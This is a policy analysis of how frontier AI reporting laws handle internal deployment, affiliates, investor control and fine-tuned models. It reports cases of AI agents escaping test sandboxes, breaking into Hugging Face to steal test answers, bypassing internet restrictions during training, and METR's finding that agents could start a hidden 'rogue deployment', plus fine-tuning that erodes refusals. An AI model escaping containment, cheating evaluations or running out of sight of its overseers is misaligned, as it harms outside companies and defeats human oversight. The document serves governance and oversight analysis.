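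Suppose Larkfield makes a helpful-only variant of Wren 2, its best public model, and researchers use the variant to write training data. All three definitions cover it, but for different reasons. Stix and colleagues would include it because no outsider can use it. They count systems, including settings such as prompts, so Larkfield could not easily argue that the variant is just Wren 2 and already public. Charnock and colleagues would include it because writing training data is a privileged task. Delaney and colleagues would include it because it has fewer safeguards, and they name helpful-only models as an example of such systems.

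The definitions give different results if the facts change slightly. If the marketing department starts using the variant to draft advertisements, the variant is no longer doing a privileged task, though it would still help an employee who wanted to build a weapon. If Larkfield lends the variant to an outside laboratory for testing, its use is no longer strictly exclusive.

| System and use | Exclusive use (Stix) | Privileged task (Charnock) | Riskier than public systems (Delaney) |
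|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only Wren 2, writing training data | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Helpful-only Wren 2, drafting advertisements | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Helpful-only Wren 2, also on loan to an outside tester | Doubtful | Depends on the task | Covered |
| Ordinary Wren 2, maintaining training code | Not covered | Covered | Not covered, unless extra permissions raise the risk |
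| Wren 3, reviewing contracts | Covered | Not covered | Covered |

The risk definition handles the helpful-only variant best, but Larkfield would have to judge the risk before it knew whether it had to report. The privileged-task definition is easier to apply, since a company knows what work it has given a model, and it is the only definition that clearly covers ordinary Wren 2 at work on training code. A rule could cover any system that meets either definition. Companies' own policies already come close to the risk definition. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic's risk reports are to cover internal models that may pose risks beyond those of its public ones, and that OpenAI's safety policy applies to internal agents that substantially extend what its systems can do.

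The state laws are broader than any of the three definitions in one respect, because they refer to internal use of a developer's frontier models for any task, whether or not the models are public.

### Mythos Preview's six weeks

An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was available inside the company from 24 February 2026, six weeks before Anthropic announced the model on 7 April. Staff used the model widely in the later stages of its development, and Charnock and colleagues cite the company's figure of a fourfold average gain in productivity. After the announcement, Anthropic gave access to a small group of cybersecurity partners and did not plan a general release, because the model could find and exploit unknown software flaws by itself.

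Six weeks is short compared with both the reporting schedule and the roughly six months that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally before its 2023 launch. If a company reports every 90 days and starts using a model on a date unrelated to that schedule, the chance that a report falls due within six weeks is 42/90, or about 47%. If none does, the agency's first summary covering the model would arrive after the public announcement. The chance rises to about 67% if the model is used internally for two months, which Pistillo cites as METR's estimate of the average lead of internal models over public ones.

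Delaney and colleagues propose a faster rule. A developer would keep a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe, and would have to send an update within 14 days if a new system seriously undermined it. Under this rule, a report on Mythos Preview would probably have been due by 10 March, four weeks before the announcement. Developers would still report quarterly, in case many small changes added up to a large one.

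The case also suggests where testing ends. Before using Mythos Preview widely inside the company, Anthropic set aside 24 hours to test whether the model would misbehave. Anthropic had therefore identified a point when the model would no longer only be tested but would also be used for work, although nobody outside the company knew about it at the time.

### An outside look at four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) presents the first assessment of internal risk across several companies. It covers AI agents in use at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how staff used them.

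METR concluded in its *Progress Report* (2026) that these agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without people's knowledge. This does not mean that any of them had started one, or that one could have survived an effort to shut it down.

The exercise shows that an assessment can cover a company's internal agents over a fixed period, without anyone having to wait for a release or decide which update counts as a new model. It also shows that companies can share this kind of information without giving away their secrets, since METR reported that, except where it noted otherwise, the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions. But METR's access was voluntary, so a company with something to hide could have declined.

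### The Hugging Face breach

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI revealed that the attack had come from its own agents during an internal test of hacking ability. The agents used two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased one. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block dangerous hacking and had put the agents in a closed environment with no internet access. The agents got out, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test, apparently without anyone telling them to.

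Even so, OpenAI may have had no legal duty to report it. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, test the breach against the states' shared definition of a critical safety incident. Only California's law was in force in July. The breach injured nobody and did no enormous damage, which leaves only the category for models that deceive their developer. That category has several conditions:

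- The model must have used deception against its developer. The agents evaded OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass the test with stolen answers, which may qualify. But the public accounts do not show whether they tried to hide what they were doing.
- This must have happened outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI was running a test, but of hacking skill on a set task. It had not designed the test to find out whether agents would attack a real company, so this condition is probably met.
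- The event must show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena think this is the hardest condition to meet, because nobody was hurt and the financial harm was limited.

A regulator could argue that an unprompted attack on a real company reveals a greater risk, but OpenAI would have had a reasonable case for staying silent. Arnold and Llerena object that a company often cannot tell whether an event involved deception or greater risk until someone investigates it, and incident reports are supposed to start that investigation. Even a compulsory report would have needed little more than a date and a short summary, and would not have had to explain how secure the test environment was or how long OpenAI took to notice.

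The FRONTIER Act would come closer to covering the breach, because it counts loss of control even when nobody is harmed. Of the three definitions of internal deployment, the one based on privileged tasks is the least certain to apply, because the agents were being evaluated and were not carrying out an evaluation for OpenAI. A rule that required reporting only once a model started useful work could miss the clearest case so far of an unreleased model harming an outsider.

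### OpenAI's pauses and staged reviews

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published the day before the company accepted responsibility for the breach, describes another problem that OpenAI's evaluations had missed. A model trained to work on long tasks failed in new ways during limited use by staff, and OpenAI suspended access. This internal use was in effect another test, and it revealed more than the earlier ones.

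In August OpenAI said that it had paused some training for two weeks and introduced new monitoring. An automated alert should reach its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of a worrying event. If they cannot show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must pause the run, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The monitoring had focused on high-risk internal deployments and the most advanced training. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI extended it to more activity in which models use tools. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes Sam Altman, the chief executive, as saying that the company's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment".

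On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past the company's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Customers could still use ChatGPT. OpenAI treated training, testing and staff use as parts of one risk, whereas most laws distinguish between them.

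On 28 September the company also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). A rule based only on release would never require a public report on a model its developer withholds, even if it does so because the model is unsafe.

OpenAI ended the pause on 1 October. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), it announced that a model must now pass one review before it moves from research to staff use and another before release. These reviews document when each model becomes a working tool. A law could start the duty to report on that date, and a regulator could check the date against the company's records.

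The drawback is that the company decides where one stage ends and the next begins. If a review brought legal duties, Larkfield would have a reason to keep calling its use of Wren 3 research. A company can also define its legal obligations narrowly. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with California's law and the European Code. The framework applies to models OpenAI has released and "in some cases internally", where the risk is that a model evades oversight. California's law mentions evading oversight only as one example of the internal-use risks a framework must address.

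### The cost of reporting every experiment

If tests can cause harm, the simplest rule would be to report every test. Anthropic's experience shows why that would not work. In July and August 2026 the company went back over more than 141,000 runs of its cybersecurity evaluations and found three cases in which models had escaped the test environment. The figures come from 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report. Suppose that each run needed a report that took ten minutes to write:

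- 141,000 × 10 minutes = 23,500 hours
- 23,500 hours ÷ 2,000 working hours a year = nearly 12 years of one person's work

An agency would then have to find the three important reports among 141,000. Under a rule that covered only escapes, Anthropic would have filed only those three. It would still have had to search all the runs, but it did that anyway, and the search was worthwhile because the two companies whose systems the models had reached did not know until Anthropic told them.

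Monitoring probably costs much more than reporting. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* puts the extra computation for OpenAI's new safety monitoring at 20% during development. OpenAI added this monitoring without any law requiring it. Charnock and colleagues did not measure the cost of reports, but they expect most of it to come at the start, when a company has to list its internal models. Later reports could reuse tests and documents the company already has.

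Kwon and Casper warn that heavy paperwork could also discourage useful research. Several of the proposals would limit this. Delaney and colleagues would let a company report only on the riskiest of several similar models and write a short update when little has changed. Arnold and Llerena suggest that a company first send a brief notice of an incident, then provide the details after dealing with it. They also want minimum standards for risk assessments. Without such standards, a company that must report its assessments can reduce its workload by doing fewer of them.

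### Choosing the moment

Suppose Larkfield begins safety tests of Wren 3 in a closed environment on 1 March. On 20 March, ten researchers start using it to write code for Larkfield's training software. On 15 April, after a review, Larkfield opens it to several hundred staff, but never releases it publicly. The possible triggers for deployment give very different dates.

| Trigger | When reporting on Wren 3 begins |
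|---|---|
| Release | Never |
| Extensive internal use | Perhaps 15 April, but Larkfield decides |
| Own use under the EU Act, on Pistillo's reading | 20 March, if any of the researchers work in the EU |
| First privileged task | 20 March |
| Riskier than any public system | 1 March if testing counts as internal deployment, otherwise 20 March |

20 March looks like the best choice for regular reports. From that day Wren 3 can change systems that Larkfield depends on, and the company's records will show when the model received access. Waiting until 15 April would leave out almost four weeks in which a faulty model could alter the training software. Starting on 1 March would include many experimental models that never do any work.

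Kwon and Casper distinguish between triggers based on what a system does and mechanical ones, such as a limit on the total inference compute a company may use before it has to report. A mechanical limit would be harder to evade, but it might not match the risk. It could serve as a backstop here, requiring Larkfield to report once Wren 3 had used a set amount of inference compute, even if Larkfield called the researchers' work a test.

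Incident reports should not wait for 20 March. The Hugging Face breach, the September escape and Anthropic's three cases all happened during tests or training, and only the failures of OpenAI's long-running model were discovered in staff use. That record may be misleading, because companies watch tests closely, hacking tests push models towards this kind of behaviour, and the public knows only about the cases that companies chose to disclose. But it is reason enough for an incident rule to cover a model from the start of training, as the state laws already do, and to include an escape from a test environment even if nobody is hurt.

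Better evidence could still change when regular reports should start. An agency could ask each large developer when each frontier model first used tools in a test, first did real work, became widely available to staff and went on sale. It could also ask at which of these stages each incident occurred. If serious incidents were still concentrated in testing, regular reports should start earlier, at least for models tested with their safeguards off. If most occurred after models became widely available to staff, starting later would spare researchers some paperwork with little loss of safety.

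## Affiliates, investors and cloud partners

The possible reporting dates for Wren 3 were based on the assumption that only Larkfield's own staff use it, but Larkfield Bio runs a copy too. Real developers also share their models, computers and profits with investors, cloud companies and parent groups. The state laws deal with these relationships mainly through the term "affiliate".

### What the affiliate definition does

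AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the Illinois General Assembly's act and New York's amended act all define an affiliate as "a person controlling, controlled by, or under common control with a specified person", even if the control runs through other companies. None of them defines control. The wording closely follows the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 405, under which control means the power to direct a company's management and policies, through votes, contracts or otherwise. A court could well borrow that meaning, and it would then be applying a control test to companies rather than to models.

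In the reporting rules of all three laws, affiliates matter only for deciding whether a frontier developer is a large one. The developer adds its affiliates' revenue to its own, but its framework, internal-use summaries and incident reports need to cover only its own frontier models. If Larkfield Bio trained a frontier model, Larkfield would not have to report it. Larkfield Bio would itself be a frontier developer, and a large one because Larkfield's $900 million in revenue would be added to its own.

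Illinois and New York define "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert", so an agency could argue that two sister companies that train a model together are a single developer. California's list of definitions does not include "person".

### The revenue test in numbers

Suppose Firm A has trained a frontier model, Firm B has not, and each had revenue of $300 million last year.

- If one parent controls both, the total is $300 million + $300 million = $600 million. A is a large frontier developer. B has no duties, because it has trained nothing.
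- If A owns 40% of B without controlling it, only A's $300 million counts, and A is not large. Even if the laws counted 40% of B's revenue, the total would be $300 million + $120 million = $420 million.
- If A owns 40% of B and can choose most of its directors, A controls B and the total is $600 million again.

The second case is less certain than it looks, because the banking rule that Ball and Ramakrishnan cite would treat 40% of the voting shares as control regardless of the contract terms. A borderline company can't be sure of its status until a court or an agency defines control.

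The state laws also don't specify whether to exclude sales between the two firms. They refer to the gross revenues that a developer and its affiliates "collectively had". If A earned $120 million of its revenue from B, the pair took only $480 million from outsiders, and consolidated accounts would show that lower figure.

Counting affiliates mainly affects a lab with few sales and a rich parent. It doesn't matter to the biggest labs. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's stock-market filing, reports that Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

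### Is a sister company a third party?

Whether giving a model to an affiliate counts as deployment depends on whether the affiliate is a third party, and the statutes contain support for either answer.

Larkfield Bio is a separate legal person, and the legislatures grouped affiliates together for revenue but not for deployment. The Illinois audit rules offer some support for treating Larkfield Bio as a third party. They bar a developer from hiring a "third party" as auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. Part of that ban would be unnecessary if "third party" already excluded related companies.

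A large developer's transparency report, however, must describe how far "third-party evaluators" took part in its risk assessments. If affiliates counted as third parties, Larkfield could have its sister company test Wren 3 and present the result as outside evaluation. The report must also give the model's release date, which makes little sense for a private transfer between affiliates.

Treating affiliates as insiders seems the better reading, and it sacrifices less oversight than it first appears to. If Larkfield Bio is not a third party, its work with the copy is most naturally classed as internal use, and Larkfield's confidential summaries should cover any assessment of that work. The worst result would be for Larkfield to argue both that Larkfield Bio is too close to count as a third party and that it is too separate for its use to be internal. The legislatures could prevent this by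 specifying that an affiliate's use is internal until somebody outside the group gets access.

Incident reporting needs a further rule. The copy is still Wren 3, so Larkfield would have to report a critical safety incident at Larkfield Bio. But California's 15-day deadline starts when Larkfield discovers the incident, and Larkfield Bio has no duty to tell Larkfield about it. AGORA's text does let members of the public report incidents, so Larkfield Bio could file a report voluntarily.

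### New York's ownership list

From January 2027, the disclosure statement that a large frontier developer files in New York must identify its major owners. The amended text from the New York State Senate sets two thresholds:

- If the developer or its ultimate parent is privately or closely held, the statement lists everyone with a beneficial interest of 5% or more in the developer, and everyone who formerly had one in the preceding five years.
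- If the owner or ultimate parent is publicly traded, the statement lists only those with 50% or more.

A company that operates a frontier model in New York without a current statement, or gives false information in one, faces a penalty of $1,000 a day. The large developers also share the cost of running the scheme. The state will publish a list of developers that have filed, but the act does not require it to publish who owns them. Illinois uses the same ownership thresholds and daily penalty. Kwon and Casper point out that California has no register.

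Whether a lab must name its investors under the New York rule can depend on whether it is listed on a stock market. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, six weeks before the rule takes effect. Amazon then held 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4% (Lichtenberg 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*). Because Anthropic is listed, it doesn't have to name either investor in its statement, as it would have if it had stayed private. Little information is lost in this case, because the prospectus gives the figures. OpenAI would have to name Microsoft, which holds a stake of about 27%, as long as OpenAI stayed private.

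### Microsoft's rights in OpenAI's models

Microsoft's rights in OpenAI's technology changed twice in seven months. An October 2025 agreement, summarised by Glenn K. Lockwood, separated "research IP" (confidential methods for developing models) from other intellectual property. Microsoft would keep its rights to research IP until 2030 or until a panel verified that OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence, whichever came first.

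OpenAI and Microsoft amended their deal in April 2026. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Next Phase of Microsoft Partnership*, Microsoft keeps a licence to the intellectual property in OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI can sell through any cloud company, though its products normally still launch first on Microsoft's Azure. The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI’s technology* adds that Microsoft kept its 27% stake and that OpenAI will keep paying it a share of revenue through 2030, up to a cap.

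An ownership test assigns none of OpenAI's systems to Microsoft, because its 27% stake is not a majority. A control test can assign different copies of a model to different companies. OpenAI trains the models, sets their safeguards and can withdraw them from its own services. If Microsoft uses its licence to run a copy itself, Microsoft decides what tools that copy has and when to switch it off. Microsoft would therefore report on its own copies, and OpenAI on the rest. Microsoft also has a large financial interest in OpenAI. Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion of revenue in the quarter to the end of September, about 11% of Microsoft's total.

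Under the state laws, a minority investor without control is a third party. A new OpenAI model would therefore count as deployed on the day OpenAI made it available for Microsoft to use, even if no customer had seen it. OpenAI would not have to publish a transparency report if it shared the model mainly for Microsoft to evaluate.

### The cloud companies' stakes in Anthropic

Amazon and Google together own 28% of Anthropic, all of it in non-voting stock. The seven founders keep control through a single special share, held by a company they organised. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) projects that company's voting power at 50.1%, based on figures that predate the final prospectus. Anthropic would therefore have no majority owner under an ownership test based on shares, but the founders would hold a majority under one based on votes.

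New York's list may also miss the founders' share, because it is unclear whether one share with half the votes is a "fifty percent or greater interest". Anthropic might therefore name nobody in its statement. Mowshowitz expects a body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust to run Anthropic once enough of the founders have left, so control could change hands without anyone selling a large stake.

The cloud companies have other kinds of influence. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the computing power. About 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue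 targets. The chip company Broadcom has also agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes instead of cash for chip rent.

These terms concern money, chips and customers. They could affect how fast Anthropic trains a model or how soon it wants to sell one, but they do not by themselves let an investor change Claude's weights or safeguards. A cloud company's one direct power is to cut off the computers it supplies, which would probably breach its contract and would not stop every copy of Claude. A funding announcement from GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, describes Amazon Web Services as Anthropic's main cloud provider and training partner, but also lists computing deals with Google, Broadcom and SpaceX. On these facts, Claude counts as Anthropic's under a control test. A cloud company that ran its own copy of Claude and chose that copy's permissions would be in the same position as Microsoft.

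### A lab inside a larger group

Google DeepMind is the AI lab inside Google, which belongs to Alphabet. The ownership and control tests give the same result here because Google owns the lab, can direct its work and can stop any of its models. The remaining question is which legal entity has to file.

Suppose one subsidiary in such a group trains a frontier model and sells nothing. It is still a large developer because the affiliate definition adds the group's revenue to its own. If its sister companies counted as third parties, it would have to publish a report before engineers elsewhere in the group could use the model. If they don't, the whole group's use is internal and goes into the confidential summaries. Treating that use as internal suits a group like Google much better, and there is no obvious reason to apply a different rule to Larkfield and Larkfield Bio.

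| Arrangement | Who can run, modify or stop the models | Ownership test | Control test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | OpenAI for its own services, Microsoft for any copies it runs | Not Microsoft | OpenAI, except for Microsoft's copies |
| Amazon, Google and Anthropic | Anthropic, though each cloud company could cut off its own computers | The founders if votes count, nobody if shares do | Anthropic, except for any copies a cloud company directs |
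| Google DeepMind and Google | Google | Google | Google |

### Influence that merger law misses

Competition authorities have already examined whether partnerships like these give one company control over another. Vaithyanathan (2026), in *Why Merger Law Misses Frontier AI's Ownership Structure*, counts eight deals that authorities in four jurisdictions have reviewed since late 2023. Nearly all fell outside merger law, which generally applies only when one company gains enough power over another's strategic decisions to count as controlling it.

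The British decision on Microsoft and OpenAI contains the fullest reasoning. The Competition and Markets Authority found that Microsoft had a high degree of "material influence" over OpenAI's commercial policy. It based this on Microsoft's investment, its informal access to OpenAI's governance, its exclusive supply of computing power and its exclusive licence to the technology. The authority still concluded that Microsoft did not have control, partly because OpenAI had found other investors. Microsoft had also exchanged its exclusive supply of computing power for a right of first refusal, which let OpenAI build capacity with other partners. The authority acknowledged that no "bright line" separates influence from control.

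Vaithyanathan argues that a large company can get much of what an acquisition would give it by combining a minority stake, a computing contract and exclusive rights, none of which meets the legal threshold on its own. Advisers openly recommend structuring deals with that threshold in mind. Brazil nonetheless ordered a review of Microsoft's deal with the AI company Inflection because it considered the deal similar in substance to an ordinary acquisition. Lichtenberg reports that Lina Khan, who opened an American inquiry into such partnerships as chair of the Federal Trade Commission, has said the stakes in Anthropic create "the deep kind of conflicts" that worried regulators.

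The argument has weakened for Microsoft and OpenAI since the British authority's decision. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal in October 2025, and its licence became non-exclusive in April 2026. Vaithyanathan discusses the first change but not the second. The argument looks stronger for Anthropic, whose biggest suppliers are also its investors and resellers.

Even if merger law does miss too much, that alone isn't a reason for investors to report on a lab's models. Merger law protects competition, which an investor can harm by influencing prices or strategy without knowing anything about the models. A safety agency needs facts about what a system can do and what it has done, which an investor may not have.

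### Why a large investor is not always a controller

Vaithyanathan concedes that any standard broad enough to cover scattered influence would also cover ordinary investment. Anthropic sold $26 billion of shares privately alongside its public offering, and the buyers included Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, AMD and Micron. If every sizeable investor counted as a controller, several companies might have to report on Claude despite knowing little more about it than its customers do.

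If investors had a legal duty to report on Anthropic's unreleased models, Anthropic would have to describe those models to rivals such as Google, which sells Gemini to many of the businesses that Anthropic wants as customers. Anthropic's prospectus already warns that cloud providers may learn things about its operations that help them compete.

Treating investors as affiliates would also defeat the revenue test. Suppose a lab with $20 million in revenue sold 15% of its shares to Google and then trained a model just above the compute threshold. If Google counted as an affiliate, the lab would have all the duties of a company with hundreds of billions in revenue. That would make some sense if Google were paying for the training, but a test based on the lab's own spending would identify such cases more directly.

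It would be better to disclose an investor's influence than to count the lab's systems as the investor's. American accounting rules already take a similar approach when they require a company to disclose the most it could lose on an entity it does not consolidate. An agency reviewing a decision to release a model might want to know that billions of dollars in funding depended on revenue targets, even if the investor had no say in the safeguards.

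### Contract terms that would settle a dispute

Suppose a cloud company owns 40% of Larkfield and receives a copy of Wren 3 under a licence. Larkfield and the cloud company each insist that the other should report on it. These terms would settle most of the argument:

- whether the cloud company can read and alter the weights, or only run them in a locked form;
- who chooses the copy's tools, permissions, safeguards and customers;
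- whether Larkfield can withdraw the copy at any time or only after a breach, and whether it has the technical means to do so;
- whether the cloud company can appoint Larkfield's directors or block a release, or can only protect its investment, for instance by vetoing a sale of the company;
- whether the licence covers unreleased models, and for what purposes;
- who sees the copy's activity logs, and how soon one party must tell the other about an incident.

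The fourth term helps decide whether the cloud company is an affiliate, and the fifth helps decide whether the handover counts as deployment. The other terms show who controls the copy.

In one version of the contract, the cloud company stores encrypted weights, cannot change them, and must shut the copy down within an hour if Larkfield asks. Larkfield chooses the tools, safeguards and customers. Larkfield controls that copy and should report on it. In another version, the cloud company can fine-tune the weights, remove safeguards and pick its own customers, while Larkfield can intervene only after a breach. The cloud company then controls the copy, whether it owns 4% of Larkfield or none of it. Larkfield might still lead the filing because it trained the model, but it would need the cloud company's information.

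The term about incidents matters even when nobody disputes who is in control. New York's 72-hour reporting period starts only once Larkfield itself knows enough about what happened. If the cloud company waits a week before telling Larkfield, the state may not hear until ten days after the incident, without Larkfield having broken the law. A clause requiring notice within 24 hours would cut that to four days at most. New York's act lets a large developer argue that someone else was responsible for the harm, but that does not excuse a failure to report it.

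Outsiders usually can't check such terms. Rijo found that large parts of Anthropic's commercial contracts were blacked out, including the revenue targets behind Google's funding. Securities rules allow this for details that are confidential and not material to investors. A safety agency may need details that investors don't. New York's office could ask for them without a new law, because the act requires the disclosure statement to contain "all the information required by the office". It could require each large developer to list everyone outside the company who can alter, run or shut down one of its frontier models, and to attach the contract clauses that give them that power.

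## Fine-tuned and distilled models

A licence may let a partner alter a model as well as run it. Larkfield's insurer has already fine-tuned Wren 2 on claims files. Whether the fine-tuned version differs enough from Wren 2 to need its own report is a separate question from who would have to write that report. A law can clearly require the report without giving anyone the duty to write it.

### What each method takes from the original

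Fine-tuning starts with the original model's weights and adjusts them. *Merging* combines the weights of two or more finished models, for instance by averaging them, and needs almost no new training. *Distillation* trains one model, the student, to imitate the answers of another, the teacher. The student has its own weights and is usually smaller, but it can learn to do much of what the teacher can do. A company can distil a model by collecting its answers, without ever having had its weights.

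Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, rank changes to a model from shallow to deep, with fine-tuning and distillation at the deep end. At the shallow end, customers write standing instructions, adjust settings such as how random the answers are, or connect the model to a store of documents. Each of these can change what the system does, but none alters the weights.

### American rules on later training

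California counts the computing power used in the original training run as well as in later fine-tuning, so the insurer's version of Wren 2 is a frontier model if Wren 2 is one. The insurer is probably not a frontier developer, however. In the text that AGORA reproduces, a company that trains a frontier model qualifies only if the company itself "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to pass the threshold, and Larkfield used nearly all of the computing power that went into the insurer's version.

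Under the same wording, a frontier model could have no frontier developer. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and an unrelated company trains it further with another 2 × 10²⁵. The total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP passes the threshold, but neither company used that much. A court could decide that the second company also "used" the first company's computation, but that reading would make anyone who fine-tuned Wren 2, even briefly, a frontier developer.

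The act also does not define when a model is "substantially modified" and so needs a new transparency report. Large developers must explain in their frameworks how they decide, but smaller frontier developers don't need a framework, so they don't have to explain. Larkfield hosts the insurer's version and makes it available to the insurer, so Larkfield is arguably deploying it. If fine-tuning on claims files were a substantial modification, Larkfield would have to publish a report for the insurer's version and for every other customer's own version. Larkfield therefore has good reason to write its framework so that customers' fine-tuning doesn't count as substantial modification.

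SB 1047, the vetoed Californian bill, instead set numerical thresholds for fine-tuning. Its final definition, which Bullock and colleagues quote in *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, counted a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a separate covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cost more than $10 million. That compute threshold is 30% of the compute of a 10²⁶ FLOP model but only 3% of that of a 10²⁷ FLOP model, so proportionally less fine-tuning would have met it as models grew.

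New York's RAISE Act originally covered distilled models too, but Maldonado notes that the March 2026 amendments dropped them in favour of California's language. The most natural reading of that language counts only a distilled model's own training toward the threshold, because the model has separate weights and so is not obviously a modification of the model it was distilled from. If the distilled model falls below the threshold, California encourages but does not require a frontier developer to report incidents involving it.

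### The European one-third rule

European duties fall on a model's *provider*, the company that develops the model or has it developed and places it on the market under its own name. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat someone who modifies another company's model as the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicator, the Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. The guidelines do not bind providers or courts, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

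Take a base model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so that a third is 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Change to the base model | Compute used for the change | Does a modifier become a provider? |
|---|---|---|
| One company adds 17% | 5.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP | No |
| One company adds 40% | 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Yes |
| Two companies in turn each add 20% | 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP each | Neither, on the plain text |
| One company adds 17% twice | 1.02 × 10²⁵ FLOP in all | Unclear |
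| The original developer adds any amount | Any | The test does not apply |

In the third case, the two companies together add as much compute as the single company that adds 40%, but the guidelines compare each modification with the original and have no rule for adding up successive modifications. The second company may have a higher limit than the first. If its "original" is the version it received, which took 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, its limit is a third of that, or 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

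A draft of the guidelines dealt with part of this problem. According to Hacker and Holweg, a modifier would also have become a provider if its work took the combined compute from below 10²⁵ FLOP, the European threshold for systemic risk, to above it. The draft would have covered a company that added 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to a model trained with 9 × 10²⁴. Hacker and Holweg approved because the rule would have stopped companies from avoiding the heavier duties by splitting development among themselves. The final section on modifiers leaves the rule out. The rule would not have helped in the earlier example, where the base model is already past the threshold.

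The fourth case is open because the guidelines do not settle whether one company's changes over time are counted together. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Orrick, advises modifiers to keep a running total in case they are.

The European Commission treats everything the original developer does to a model after the start of its main training run, or has others do on its behalf, as part of the same model's lifecycle, even if the developer doubles the compute. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a comparison of the draft and final texts, points out that the final version expressly limits the one-third test to downstream companies. The original developer must still keep its documentation up to date and assess systemic risk continuously, so it gains little by calling an update minor. The regular company reports that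 Ball and Ramakrishnan propose would have much the same effect.

A modifier's legal status can depend on whether the original developer disclosed how much compute it used. If the modifier does not know that figure and cannot estimate it, the guidelines replace the limit with a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. The company that added 17% used 5.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so it would be a provider under that limit.

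Merged models are harder to classify. If someone merges two models that each took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, then under the guidelines the merged model's compute includes the training of both. The total is 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the systemic-risk threshold. But the merging itself takes almost no computation, so whoever did it is clearly a provider only if the second model's training counts as compute used to modify the first.

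A modifier that becomes a provider must document its changes and the new training data, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. If the model is a systemic-risk model, the category for the most powerful models, the guidelines also require the modifier to notify the Commission, assess risk and report serious incidents. The FAQ doesn't mention these additional duties.

For modifications below the one-third limit, neither the AI Act nor the guidelines specify who is responsible for the modified model. Orrick infers that the original provider is, unless the modifier markets the model under its own name. The Act doesn't require modifiers to tell the original provider anything, so Orrick suggests that providers write reporting duties and audit rights into their contracts.

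A modifier can acquire European duties through the use it makes of a system, as well as through the compute it trains with. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a study from a Brussels think tank, points out that a new use can move a system into a higher risk category. If the insurer used its version to price health insurance, it would probably become the provider of a high-risk system, however little it had trained the model.

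### How little training can weaken safeguards

The guidelines give an approximate formula for the training compute of many language models: six times the number of weights times the number of *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. A model with 100 billion weights trained on 50 trillion tokens takes 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the same as the base model above. Suppose the insurer's claims files contain 10 million tokens and the training goes through them once:

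- fine-tuning: 6 × 10¹¹ × 10⁷ = 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP
- a third of the original: 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The insurer would need about 1.7 million times as much training to reach the limit. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the test and calls it "primarily forward-looking".

Much smaller changes can affect safety. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, such as for help with a weapon. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) reports that models often refuse substantially fewer harmful requests after fine-tuning for a specialised field. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that even minimal fine-tuning on harmful material can substantially weaken refusals. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) reports a similar problem in agents that work with images as well as text.

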